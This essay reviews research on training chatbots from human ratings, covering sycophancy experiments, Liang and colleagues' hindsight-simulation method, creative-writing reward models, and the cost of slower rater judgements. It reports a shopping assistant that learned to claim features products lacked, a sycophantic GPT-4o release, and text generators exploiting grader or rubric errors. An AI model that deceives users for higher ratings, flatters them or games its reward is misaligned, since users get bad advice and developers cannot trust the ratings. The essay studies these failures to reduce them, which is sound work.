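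The effect on quality ratings is large enough to matter in training. The confidence interval for the live chats implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of roughly 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen agreeable chat would be rated higher than a randomly chosen chat with the other version about 59% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward advantage of about 0.36. Training with a β of 5 would then raise the share of agreeable replies from 50% to about 86%. These figures are only a rough guide, since each participant talked to one version and never chose between the two.

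The comparison in the live chats was also stark, because the alternative chatbot condemned whatever the user had done, which is not how a sensible friend gives advice. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. A reply that sympathised with the user and then asked how the other person had felt might have earned higher ratings than either version. If so, training on first reactions would do less harm than the experiments suggest.

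### A high rating and a bad outcome

Cheng and colleagues argue that the agreeable replies served people badly. The participants did not necessarily come to share this judgement. The researchers could appeal to the forum's verdict on the imagined disputes, but for the real ones they had only the participant's side of the story. They had also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some people may have been right not to apologise.

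Participants gave their ratings after writing down their impressions of the reply or the chatbot, so a few minutes' thought did not remove the preference for agreement. At the end of the live experiment, the researchers told everyone that they had set the chatbot's stance in advance and it was not a real judgement of the participant's behaviour. If they had then asked for a second quality rating, they could have seen how many people withdrew their first.

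Even a much later rating might not reveal bad advice. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he skipped his sister's birthday dinner because he was tired. It replies that he was right to look after himself, and he rates the reply 6 out of 7. In one version, his sister rings him a week later and explains that she had planned to announce her engagement. He apologises, and now thinks the reply deserved a 2. In another version, she says nothing and gradually stops inviting him. He remains sure he was right and still gives the reply a 6, although the advice did him more harm than in the first version.

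This happens because the reply changed the beliefs he would use to judge it. Reflection will not help him much if he keeps thinking about the dispute as the chatbot described it. He needs information from somewhere else, such as the phone call from his sister. A training method that gives raters this kind of information would address the problem more directly than one that only makes them wait.

### Showing the rater what happened next

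Liang and colleagues, whose shopping assistant learned to claim features that products lacked, developed a method that reveals the outcome before anyone judges the advice. They call it Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, or RLHS. In their main task, a customer wants something specific, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. The chatbot can see a table listing each product's price and eight features. The customer can't see the features and has to ask. Training proceeds as follows:

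1. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer. It talks to the chatbot, then buys one of the products or none.
2. The same large model simulates what happens next. With "partial hindsight", the customer learns only some of the facts, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. With "oracle hindsight", the customer learns all of them.
3. Still playing the customer, the large model compares two such episodes, each with its outcome, and picks the one with the better service. This choice is the preference label.
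4. The researchers train a reward model on the labels and use it to train the chatbot. Alternatively, they use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the labels without a separate reward model.

The comparison condition left out the second step, so the customer judged the service straight after the conversation. Each of the three tasks (choosing products, restaurants and online courses) had 11,000 labels.

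Liang and colleagues used a score they call true utility to measure how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that fails the requirement scores −1. Buying something suitable scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $1,600 when the cheapest suitable television costs $1,000 scores about 0.63.

An example shows why the second step matters. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot says so, and the customer buys nothing and scores 0. A dishonest one says that the cheapest television has it. If the customer is 90% sure that this is true, she expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, so she prefers the dishonest chatbot when asked straight away. Once she learns that the television lacks 8K, her score is −1 and she prefers the honest one. She still wants the same things, but her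 preference no longer depends on a prediction that the chatbot influenced.

When one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B, was trained on immediate ratings with a reward model, its simulated customers had an average true utility of −0.71, although nearly all of them gave the highest satisfaction rating. When it was trained with partial hindsight instead, the average was +0.18. The researchers then replaced the large simulator with Llama-2-7B as it was before this training, which predicted outcomes less accurately, and the average was still +0.12.

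Liang and colleagues argue that a poor simulator can work because it doesn't need access to the conversation. It may wrongly predict what happens to people who buy a certain television, but the chatbot can't exploit the error by describing the television differently. The simulator's errors therefore add noise to the labels without rewarding persuasive language.

### How far ahead the rater needs to see

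Liang and colleagues also prove that a rater's preferences come close to the truth if she sees far enough ahead. They divide the time after a conversation into steps, each of which brings the user some benefit or harm. Her total benefit is the sum over all the steps, with each counting for γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is less than 1. If she sees the first N steps, the part of the difference between two conversations that she misses is at most

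γ^(N+1) × (rmax − rmin) / (1 − γ),

where rmax and rmin are the largest and smallest benefits possible in one step. Suppose each step is a day, benefits range from −1 to 1, and γ is 0.9. The limit is 18 for a rater who sees nothing beyond the conversation, 2.2 for one who sees 20 days, and 0.09 for one who sees 50.

The one-line proof adds up the steps that the rater does not see. To turn benefits into preference labels, the researchers assume that she chooses between conversations according to a Bradley-Terry formula applied to their benefits. The probability that she picks one conversation over the other then approaches that of a rater who could see everything.

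The theorem applies only if the benefits in one step are limited, the distant future matters less than the near future, and the rater's preferences stay the same throughout. It also guarantees only that the worst possible error shrinks as N grows, and the actual error can rise for a time. For example, a television that works well for 20 days and then catches fire will look better after 20 days than it did in the shop. If a simulator supplies the 50 days, looking further ahead doesn't correct the simulator's mistakes.

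### People who rated the same chatbot twice

Liang and colleagues also tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate ratings, and half used a version trained with partial hindsight. Each person received a requirement such as 8K resolution, asked the chatbot about the products, and decided whether to buy one. Everyone then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. After that, buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

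| Average | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Unlike the participants in the sycophancy experiments, many of these people revised their first rating. Satisfaction with the first chatbot fell by more than a point once people knew the outcome, while satisfaction with the second hardly changed. Before the outcome, the two chatbots had nearly equal ratings, so a developer with only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either. Afterwards, the difference was large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

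Among people who used the chatbot trained with hindsight, those who gave higher immediate ratings tended to have got a better deal, but there was no significant relationship among people who used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. A likely reason is that customers can judge service fairly well when they have accurate information, and training on their immediate ratings had taught the second chatbot to give them inaccurate information. A developer who finds before training that first reactions predict quality therefore can't assume that they still will afterwards.

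Training on the shopping task also affected results on other tests. On a set of tests for made-up facts, average accuracy was 0.44 for the original Llama-3-8B, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings, and 0.50 after training with hindsight. On a test of sycophancy, which measures how far a model shifts its answers to suit a user's preferences, the scores were 0.685, 0.700 and 0.667 in the same order, with lower being better. The differences in sycophancy are small, and these tests do not cover a chatbot's taste in poetry or its willingness to take someone's side in a quarrel.

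The human study was artificial in other ways. Participants did not spend their own money, the researchers gave them their requirements, and each chatbot's answers were written in advance. Of these, the clear requirement matters most for creative writing. Participants did not have to decide whether they wanted 8K resolution, and they could all agree on whether the television had it.

### What could count as an outcome for a poem

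Someone who reads a poem for pleasure won't later discover anything equivalent to the television's lack of 8K. She may think about the poem on the bus, reread it, or forget it. Mainly, her opinion of it will change or stay the same, and that opinion is what the developer was trying to measure.

Suppose a developer used RLHS to train a chatbot to write poems. A rater reads a new poem, then sees a simulated outcome: "A week later you reread this poem and found the ending sentimental." She lowers her score. But the simulator had to evaluate the ending to generate that sentence, so the score records the simulator's evaluation, which the rater only confirmed. She might have liked the ending just as much a week later.

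The explanation for why a poor simulator can work also doesn't apply to poems. A shopping simulator can leave out what the chatbot said because the television's features don't depend on it. A poem consists of the chatbot's words, so the simulator has to process them to predict how anyone will feel about it. The text generator can therefore learn to write whatever the simulator overrates. For example, if the simulator predicts that every mention of a dead grandmother will stay with readers for weeks, the generator will write many poems that mention one.

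Some creative writing has outcomes that people can observe. A best man who asks a chatbot for a wedding speech finds out whether the guests laughed, and a father who asks for a bedtime story finds out whether his daughter fell asleep and whether she asks for it again the next night. A user can also learn that a character in a story set in 1890 could not have been listening to the radio. Here a later rating can draw on facts that the person didn't have when he first read the text, much as in the shopping task. The outcomes are still noisy, because guests laugh more at a good party and a tired child may fall asleep even if the story is bad.

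When someone reads a poem alone, the only way to get real hindsight is to ask her again later. Each step in the theorem could then stand for a day, and the benefit at each step for the pleasure or insight the poem brings her that day. Suppose one poem gives her 6 units on the first day and nothing later. Another gives her 4 units on the first day and 1 on each of the next five, because she keeps remembering a line. With γ at 0.9, the first poem totals 6 and the second about 7.7. The total still includes the first day's pleasure, and a rating taken on the sixth day would be as incomplete as one taken on the first.

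The theorem's assumption that preferences stay fixed is a problem here too. Owning a television rarely changes what someone wants from a television, but reading a poem can lead someone to like a kind of writing that used to bore her. Her immediate and later ratings then reflect different preferences, and more hindsight does not determine which should count.

### The aims that developers state

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, comes closest to the idea of considered endorsement in a passage on dependence: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". Anthropic's example is someone who asks for a piece of code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. The company thinks Claude should treat her differently if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills.

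In the document, Anthropic also tells Claude to consider users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid sycophancy and excessive engagement when these do not serve the person. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it benefits them rather than because they feel compelled. Claude is also not supposed to be paternalistic by imposing its own idea of what is good for someone. This approach is similar to Railton's view that a person's good depends on what a better-informed version of her would want for her. Both are difficult to apply because someone has to work out what she would endorse, usually without asking her.

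Anthropic says the document plays a crucial role in training, but the passage on reliance states an aim for Claude's behaviour and does not specify when to collect ratings. The company also wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off". A survey at the end of a conversation could measure that, and the man who skipped his sister's dinner would probably have reported feeling better off.

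OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction sets a different standard from Anthropic's. Someone might let a chatbot write every birthday and condolence message she sends for three years, and be satisfied throughout. If a friend then asked whether she was glad to have stopped writing to people herself, she might say no. Those three years would be a success by OpenAI's standard, but might not be by Anthropic's. OpenAI's standard is easier to measure because a company can ask people how satisfied they are, whereas Anthropic's depends on what people would say after thinking about a question that may never have occurred to them.

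A company can reward behaviour that its own written aims reject. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for how models should behave. The Decoder reported that the February 2025 version responded to criticism of overly agreeable chatbots, and quoted its phrase about "a sponge that doles out praise". About two months later, OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The company had no test for sycophancy, and the thumbs-up ratings favoured it.

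Both companies have since continued working to reduce sycophancy. When Cheng and colleagues published their experiments in March 2026, neither company commented directly on the findings, but both pointed to their recent work on the problem, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. Reducing sycophancy would help the man with the angry sister. It would do less for readers of fiction, where the corresponding fault may be a tidy ending or a familiar image rather than agreement with a particular person.

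Anthropic's test for reliance also leaves open how to judge a single story. The Reddit user who apparently wanted to stop generating stories was judging the habit, and someone asked about her reliance would be too. A developer would not learn from such judgements which stories the chatbot should write more of.

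## What creative-writing reward models learn from, and how to collect slower judgements

A developer needs judgements of particular stories to learn which kinds a chatbot should write more of. Several research teams have published such judgements and the reward models they trained on them. Many of the judgements are probably first reactions, but some come from writers who worked on a text line by line, and some involve no human reader.

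### Votes on a forum

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as preferred, with 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

A story posted earlier has more time to collect upvotes, so they kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. The winner was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

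An upvote is weaker evidence than a preference label because nobody has to read both stories. One may win just because more people opened it. Readers can take as long as they like and return to a story, but the dataset does not record whether they did. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke, while many losers felt dry or confusing. A second reading might well change these impressions, since a twist surprises a reader only once and confusion may clear up.

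The best reward models agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general-purpose model tested. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write many new stories for each of 40 prompts. In an online study, 46 crowd workers compared the stories that a reward model ranked best and worst for a prompt, with 10 to 13 workers judging each pair. They chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a lead of only about 0.33 for the top-ranked story. The reward model had learned something that applies to new stories, but much less than the 78% suggests. AI stories written for the same prompt may also be more alike than stories by different Reddit users.

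### Rankings that students checked

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *STORYALIGN*, built a test called StoryRMB, which has 1,133 sets of four stories with one marked as the best. Language models did much of the judging. For sets written entirely by AI, four models scored the stories, and what happened next depended on how far their rankings agreed:

- In 394 sets the models largely agreed. Students of English saw the ranked stories and confirmed or corrected the order. If a student could not decide, the models' ranking stood.
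- In 230 sets the models disagreed strongly, so the students ranked the stories themselves.
- Another 509 sets contained one story by a human. The researchers presumed it was the best and asked the students only to verify this. They dropped 91 further sets in which the students were unsure.

Only about a fifth of the sets therefore got their ranking from people who started from scratch. In the rest, students checked an existing answer, which a tired student can easily accept. Checking took about 30% less time than full ranking. When students scored stories themselves, they were told to read every story in the set first, which makes the comparison fairer but is not a second reading. The annotation cost about $10,000 including the software, or roughly $9 per set.

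Xia and colleagues trained their own reward model on about 100,000 pairs. Only about 6,000 compared two human-written stories by reader engagement. In about 30,000 others, the researchers paired a human-written story with a language model's rewrite of it, for instance one with a changed ending, and labelled the original as better. The best version of the reward model picked the marked story in 75% of the sets, compared with 25% for random guessing.

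### Experts' edits

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used labels from writers who had revised a text instead of choosing between two. Their data consist of 1,282 AI-written passages of 150 to 400 words, each paired with a version edited by a trained writer. They treated the edited version as better, and also used scores from 1 to 10 for each passage before and after editing.

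Their best reward model achieved 74% accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 writing comparisons from five datasets. It scored almost 100% on a dataset that paired human writing with AI imitations, 67% on pairs by two human writers, and 51% on votes by members of the public, which is close to guessing. The 74% is an average of the five dataset scores, and the accuracy over all comparisons is about 70%. A commercial program that only detects AI text scored 100% on the dataset with AI imitations, so the reward model may have scored well partly by recognising AI prose.

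Nine professional writers then ranked sets of three versions of the same text. They agreed with the reward model 66% of the time. An individual writer preferred the version the model scored higher 55% of the time when the two scores differed by half a point or less, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points.

Xia and colleagues also tested an edit-trained model from this project on StoryRMB, and both teams tested GPT-4o:

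| Model | Chakrabarty and colleagues' benchmark (guessing: 50%) | StoryRMB (guessing: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit-trained reward model | 74% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 66% |

Each model does well on one test and no better than guessing on the other. GPT-4o does badly on the first test largely because it rates AI writing above human writing. It has an advantage on the second because language models proposed many of the rankings and GPT-4o wrote some of the stories. The edit-trained model was trained on short passages and may judge whole stories less well. The figures therefore don't show which model is the better judge of writing, and a developer who chooses a reward model by its benchmark score is also choosing whose judgements to follow.

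### Whether editing forces a closer reading

A person choosing between two stories can stop as soon as one seems better, but an editor has to find something to change and can't skim a sentence while rewriting it. The writers in this dataset made about eight edits per passage, so they must have read many of the sentences closely. Their judgements were plausibly more careful than a forum vote, but Chakrabarty and colleagues did not compare editors with people who only chose between texts.

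An editor who works sentence by sentence can still miss larger faults. The edits mostly fix problems such as clichés, ornate prose and needless explanation. An editor could improve every line of the condolence message about "a long life well lived" and never notice that the dead man was 52. She also compares the text only with her own revision of it, so her edits don't show which of two different stories she would rather read again. She may also think better of the revision than another reader would, because she put work into it.

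The edit-trained model may have learned mainly to detect small faults. When the researchers applied an expert's edits to a passage one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit, although the model was trained only on passages with all of the edits or none. Sensitivity to small edits is useful for polishing a draft, but it is not evidence that the model can judge an ending.

An experiment could separate the effect of editing from the effect of spending more time. Researchers could give everyone the same two stories, one of which contains a hidden contradiction. Some people would edit both stories before choosing between them, some would read them twice, and some would read them once. If editing leads to closer reading, the editors should find the contradiction more often than people who spent the same amount of time rereading. A week later, the researchers could ask everyone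 to choose again. If the editors changed their choices less often than the others, that would suggest editing had brought them closer to considered endorsement.

### A rubric in place of a reader

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, trained a small model to write long stories without collecting any preference labels for the reward. Their detailed rubric rewarded six qualities, such as character depth and a distinctive voice, and penalised ten faults, such as predictability and over-explanation. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored each story against the rubric during training. Scoring all 7,680 stories (160 steps, with eight prompts per step and six stories per prompt) cost about $60, or less than one cent per story.

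The researchers based the rubric on narrative theory, advice from writing workshops and their own comparisons of human and AI stories. It therefore reflects considered opinions about fiction in general, but not anyone's opinion of the particular story being scored. Two people could agree with every item in the rubric and still prefer different stories.

Training can also exploit gaps in a rubric. The researchers noticed that models trained towards the positive qualities wrote increasingly purple prose, so they added a penalty for overwrought language. Two annotators who read the finished model's work without knowing its source still found the language heavy in places, and complained of contradictory details and confusing transitions. They nevertheless preferred it to the original model's work in 67.5% of comparisons, counting ties as half, with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 80%. They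 rated only 60 pieces, and their agreement was modest.

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried to derive a rubric from an expert's critiques of particular stories. The "expert" was Claude Opus 4.1, which stood in for a human. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, wrote stories of about 1,000 words, and another copy of it graded them. The method worked as follows:

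1. The expert model wrote a critique of each story in a sample and gave it a score out of 100.
2. It looked at ten stories with its own critiques and the small model's, and wrote a rubric to help the small model grade more as it did.
3. The researchers generated 20 such rubrics and kept the three that best reproduced the expert's scores on 800 other stories.
4. They trained the story writer on the small model's grades, checking regularly whether the expert's scores had begun to fall. If they had, the researchers collected new critiques and revised the rubric.

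Training directly on the expert's scores gave the largest improvement. The rubrics gave up to 35% of that improvement with about 3,000 expert gradings, a fiftieth as many as direct training used, while the small model without a rubric gave 8%. Revising the rubric after the first round added little. Fine-tuning the small model on the expert's full critiques worked better. It gave about 80% of the improvement from direct training, with as few as a twentieth of the gradings. When the researchers fine-tuned the small model on the scores alone, the story writer learned to exploit that model's errors sooner.

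These results suggest that critiques contain useful information that scores leave out. They don't show that this information reflects a human's considered judgement, because no human judged the stories. The method would also take more of a real expert's time than "ten stories" suggests, since most of the 3,000 gradings were used to compare rubrics and check progress. At 15 minutes each, the gradings would take a person 750 hours.

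### Whether a written critique stands in for reflection

Some reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique of both texts before choosing one. Whether the critique is as careful as it looks depends on what the training rewarded. If training rewarded only the final choice, a model that writes nonsense and picks at random will still earn the reward half the time.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, address this problem with about 12,000 critiques by humans. They use these to teach a second model which points a good critique of a given pair should cover. That model then checks the reward model's critique and counts the points it gets right (m), leaves out or covers incompletely (u), and gets wrong (e). The critique's score is

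2m / (2m + u + 2e).

Suppose a good critique of two poems would mention a strong opening image, a repetitive last stanza and an uneven rhythm. A critique that mentions the first two and ignores the rhythm scores 0.80. One that also praises the rhythm as perfectly even scores 0.67, because an error lowers the score more than an omission. The reward model gets credit for its critique only if it also chooses the text that people preferred. In the researchers' experiments, this improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks, including LitBench.

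The method trains a model to write accurate critiques, not just to imitate their form. But the model learns to give the kinds of explanations people give for their choices, and the experiments on jam and posters suggest that such explanations can be a poor guide to what people like. The human critiques also came from a dataset of general chatbot replies, where faults are often easier to name than in a poem.

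The critiques in *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) are based less on human reasoning. Professional screenwriters chose between stories in more than 4,000 pairs but gave no reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro then analysed each pair and chose a story itself. The researchers kept about 1,400 analyses that reached the screenwriter's choice regardless of the order in which the stories were presented, and trained their reward model to write similar ones. The model agreed with human judges 68% of the time. Its critiques may sound like a screenwriter's reasoning, but nobody knows whether any screenwriter reasoned that way. Keeping only the analyses that matched also favours pairs in which it is easy to explain why one story is better.

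In *LitBench*, reward models that chose between stories without explanation matched forum votes 78% of the time, while those trained to write a critique first matched them 72% of the time. Fein and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning adds noise to judgements of stories. That may be right, but accuracy on those votes would also have fallen if reasoning had moved the model from readers' first reactions towards what they would think later. Only second ratings from the same readers could show which explanation is correct. Researchers could take pairs in which a reader changed her mind after rereading and see which of her two choices the critique-writing model predicts. If it usually predicts the later choice, it would be reasonable to use it as a substitute for reflection.

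Calling a step "reflection" doesn't show that it captures considered judgement. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the Spring Festival. In one of their systems, two language-model "agents" argue for and against a greeting, a third judges it, and a "Reflect Agent" reviews that judgement and can overrule it. The system classified 87.6% of test greetings correctly, but the "high-quality" greetings in the test were ones that many people had clicked on or copied, so the researchers were checking its reflection against engagement. Copying is better evidence than clicking, since someone who copies a greeting has read it and probably means to send it, but it doesn't record whether they were later glad they chose it.

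### Four ways to collect a slower judgement

None of these teams had the same reader judge the same story twice. A developer who wanted both judgements could have people read everything twice in one session, ask them again later, or request a second reading only when the first judgement was close. A cheaper alternative is to ask better questions after one reading.

The prices below are invented but give an idea of the differences. They are based on raters who earn $12 an hour and take six minutes to read two 500-word stories and choose one, with a second reading taking as long as the first. Each row covers 1,000 complete pairs with one rater per pair.

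| Procedure | Paid hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One reading, one choice | 100 | $1,200 |
| One reading, separate scores for enjoyment and regard (one extra minute) | 117 | $1,400 |
| Second reading only for the closest 30% of pairs | 130 | $1,560 |
| Two readings in one session | 200 | $2,400 |
| Second reading a week later, if 20% of raters drop out | 225 | $2,700 |

Experts would cost more. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their professional writers $100 for ranking ten sets of three short texts.

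**Two readings in one session** should lose few raters, because nobody has to come back. Keeping both scores lets the developer see whether a rater's ranking of the two stories changed or both scores rose by the same amount. The main bias is towards consistency, because a rater who has just chosen story A may reread it looking for confirmation, and she will remember her answer even if the screen hides it. Tiredness may also lower the second scores, particularly for long or difficult stories. Adding a separate group that rates only after the second reading, as Kuijpers and Hakemulder suggested, would show how much giving a first rating affects the second.

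**A delayed rating** gives a rater time to forget her first answer, but some raters won't return. Nearly all the women in the poster experiment answered the later telephone survey, but each had received a free poster and only had to answer a few questions. Paid raters who must reread two stories may be less likely to return, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Suppose 60 of 100 readers first choose story A, and 20 of them would switch to B on rereading. B would then win 60 to 40. If those 20 lose interest and don't return, but 80% of the others do, the developer will count 32 votes for each story and miss the reversal.

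The developer also has to decide whether people reread the stories before the second rating. Rereading lets them catch what they missed. If they don't reread, they judge what they remember, which may be what matters for a poem whose value lies in a line that stays with them. A comparison group that waits a week without rereading would help separate these effects from ordinary changes in taste.

**Second readings for close or disputed pairs** save money by concentrating on the labels that seem most likely to change, but the evidence for this approach is limited. In the small study of repeated judgements of chatbot replies, 12 of the 29 "slightly better" judgements changed, as did 12 of the 46 "much better" ones. Rechecking only the 29 close calls would have found 12 of the 24 changes, slightly more than the nine or so that rechecking 29 judgements at random would have found on average.

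Ye and Benton tested a similar idea by selecting the stories on which the small model's grades varied most or differed most from the expert's. Rubrics based on these stories were no better than rubrics based on random ones. Their "expert" was a language model, so human raters might give a different result. Even with human raters, though, selecting by disagreement would find only the stories they are unsure about. If a pleasing but shallow story wins almost every quick vote, nobody will select it for a second reading, even if most people would later stop liking it.

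Choosing which judgements to recheck can also introduce bias. If a developer asks only the raters who disagreed with the majority to reread a pair, only they can switch, so the recheck can only strengthen the majority. StoryRMB kept the models' ranking when a student was undecided, which favours the models in the same way. A developer can avoid this by having every rater of a selected pair reread it and by adding a random sample of the pairs that looked settled.

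**Separate scores for enjoyment and regard** are cheap to collect and don't require a second session, which some raters would miss. After one reading, the rater scores how much she enjoyed each story and how good she thinks it is. The two scores can differ, as they did for the Borges story and the crime story. But raters may treat "regard" as a question about what they ought to admire, or give the same score twice to save effort. Both scores are also first reactions, so a developer who wants to know what readers come to think still has to ask again later, but could ask a small random sample both questions on both occasions.

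### Why more quick labels may not help

Since slow labels are expensive, a developer might prefer to collect several quick ones for each pair and take the majority. Whether this works depends on how often a quick label matches the considered one, meaning the choice that most readers would stand by after rereading. If each quick label matches it with probability p, and the raters judge independently, a majority of five matches it with probability

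10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

The three terms cover the cases in which exactly three, four or five of the labels match. In an invented dataset, 80% of pairs are plain and 20% are subtle. Quick labels match considered ones 75% of the time for plain pairs and 45% for subtle ones.

| Quick labels per pair | Majority matches, plain texts | Majority matches, subtle texts | Majority matches, whole dataset |
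|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 45% | 69% |
| 3 | 84% | 43% | 76% |
| 5 | 90% | 41% | 80% |
| 25 | over 99% | 31% | 86% |
| 101 | over 99% | 16% | 83% |

For plain texts, the errors are mostly noise, and extra labels cancel them out. Quick labels on subtle texts are wrong slightly more often than right, so adding more makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would see it rise from 69% to 80% with five labels and might not notice that accuracy on subtle texts had fallen. With enough labels, overall accuracy also falls back towards 80%, because the majority is then right about every plain pair and wrong about every subtle one.

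The calculation assumes that all subtle pairs are equally misleading. If quick labels instead match considered ones 90% of the time for some of these pairs and 10% for the others, and the average is still 45%, the majority of five quick labels matches the considered label 44% of the time. The harm is then smaller on average, but it falls almost entirely on the misleading pairs, where the majority matches the considered label less than 1% of the time.

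Slow labels would be worth buying mainly for subtle texts. Suppose a rater who reads twice matches the considered label 80% of the time on plain texts and 65% on subtle ones. At the prices above, three such raters cost $7.20 per pair and five quick ones cost $6. On plain texts, the majority vote of either group is right about 90% of the time, so the quick labels are better value. On subtle texts, the majority vote is right about 72% of the time with three slow raters and 41% with five quick ones.

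In practice, the developer doesn't know which texts are subtle or how often quick labels match considered ones. She could estimate the match rate for one kind of text, such as lyric poems, by taking 400 pairs and comparing one quick label for each pair with the majority of three slow ones from other raters. This would cost $3,360 if the poems took as long to read as the stories. The estimate would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and mistakes in the slow labels would pull it towards 50%, so it might fail to show that quick labels are wrong more often than right. It would still show whether they do much better than chance, and if they don't, buying more of them would waste money.
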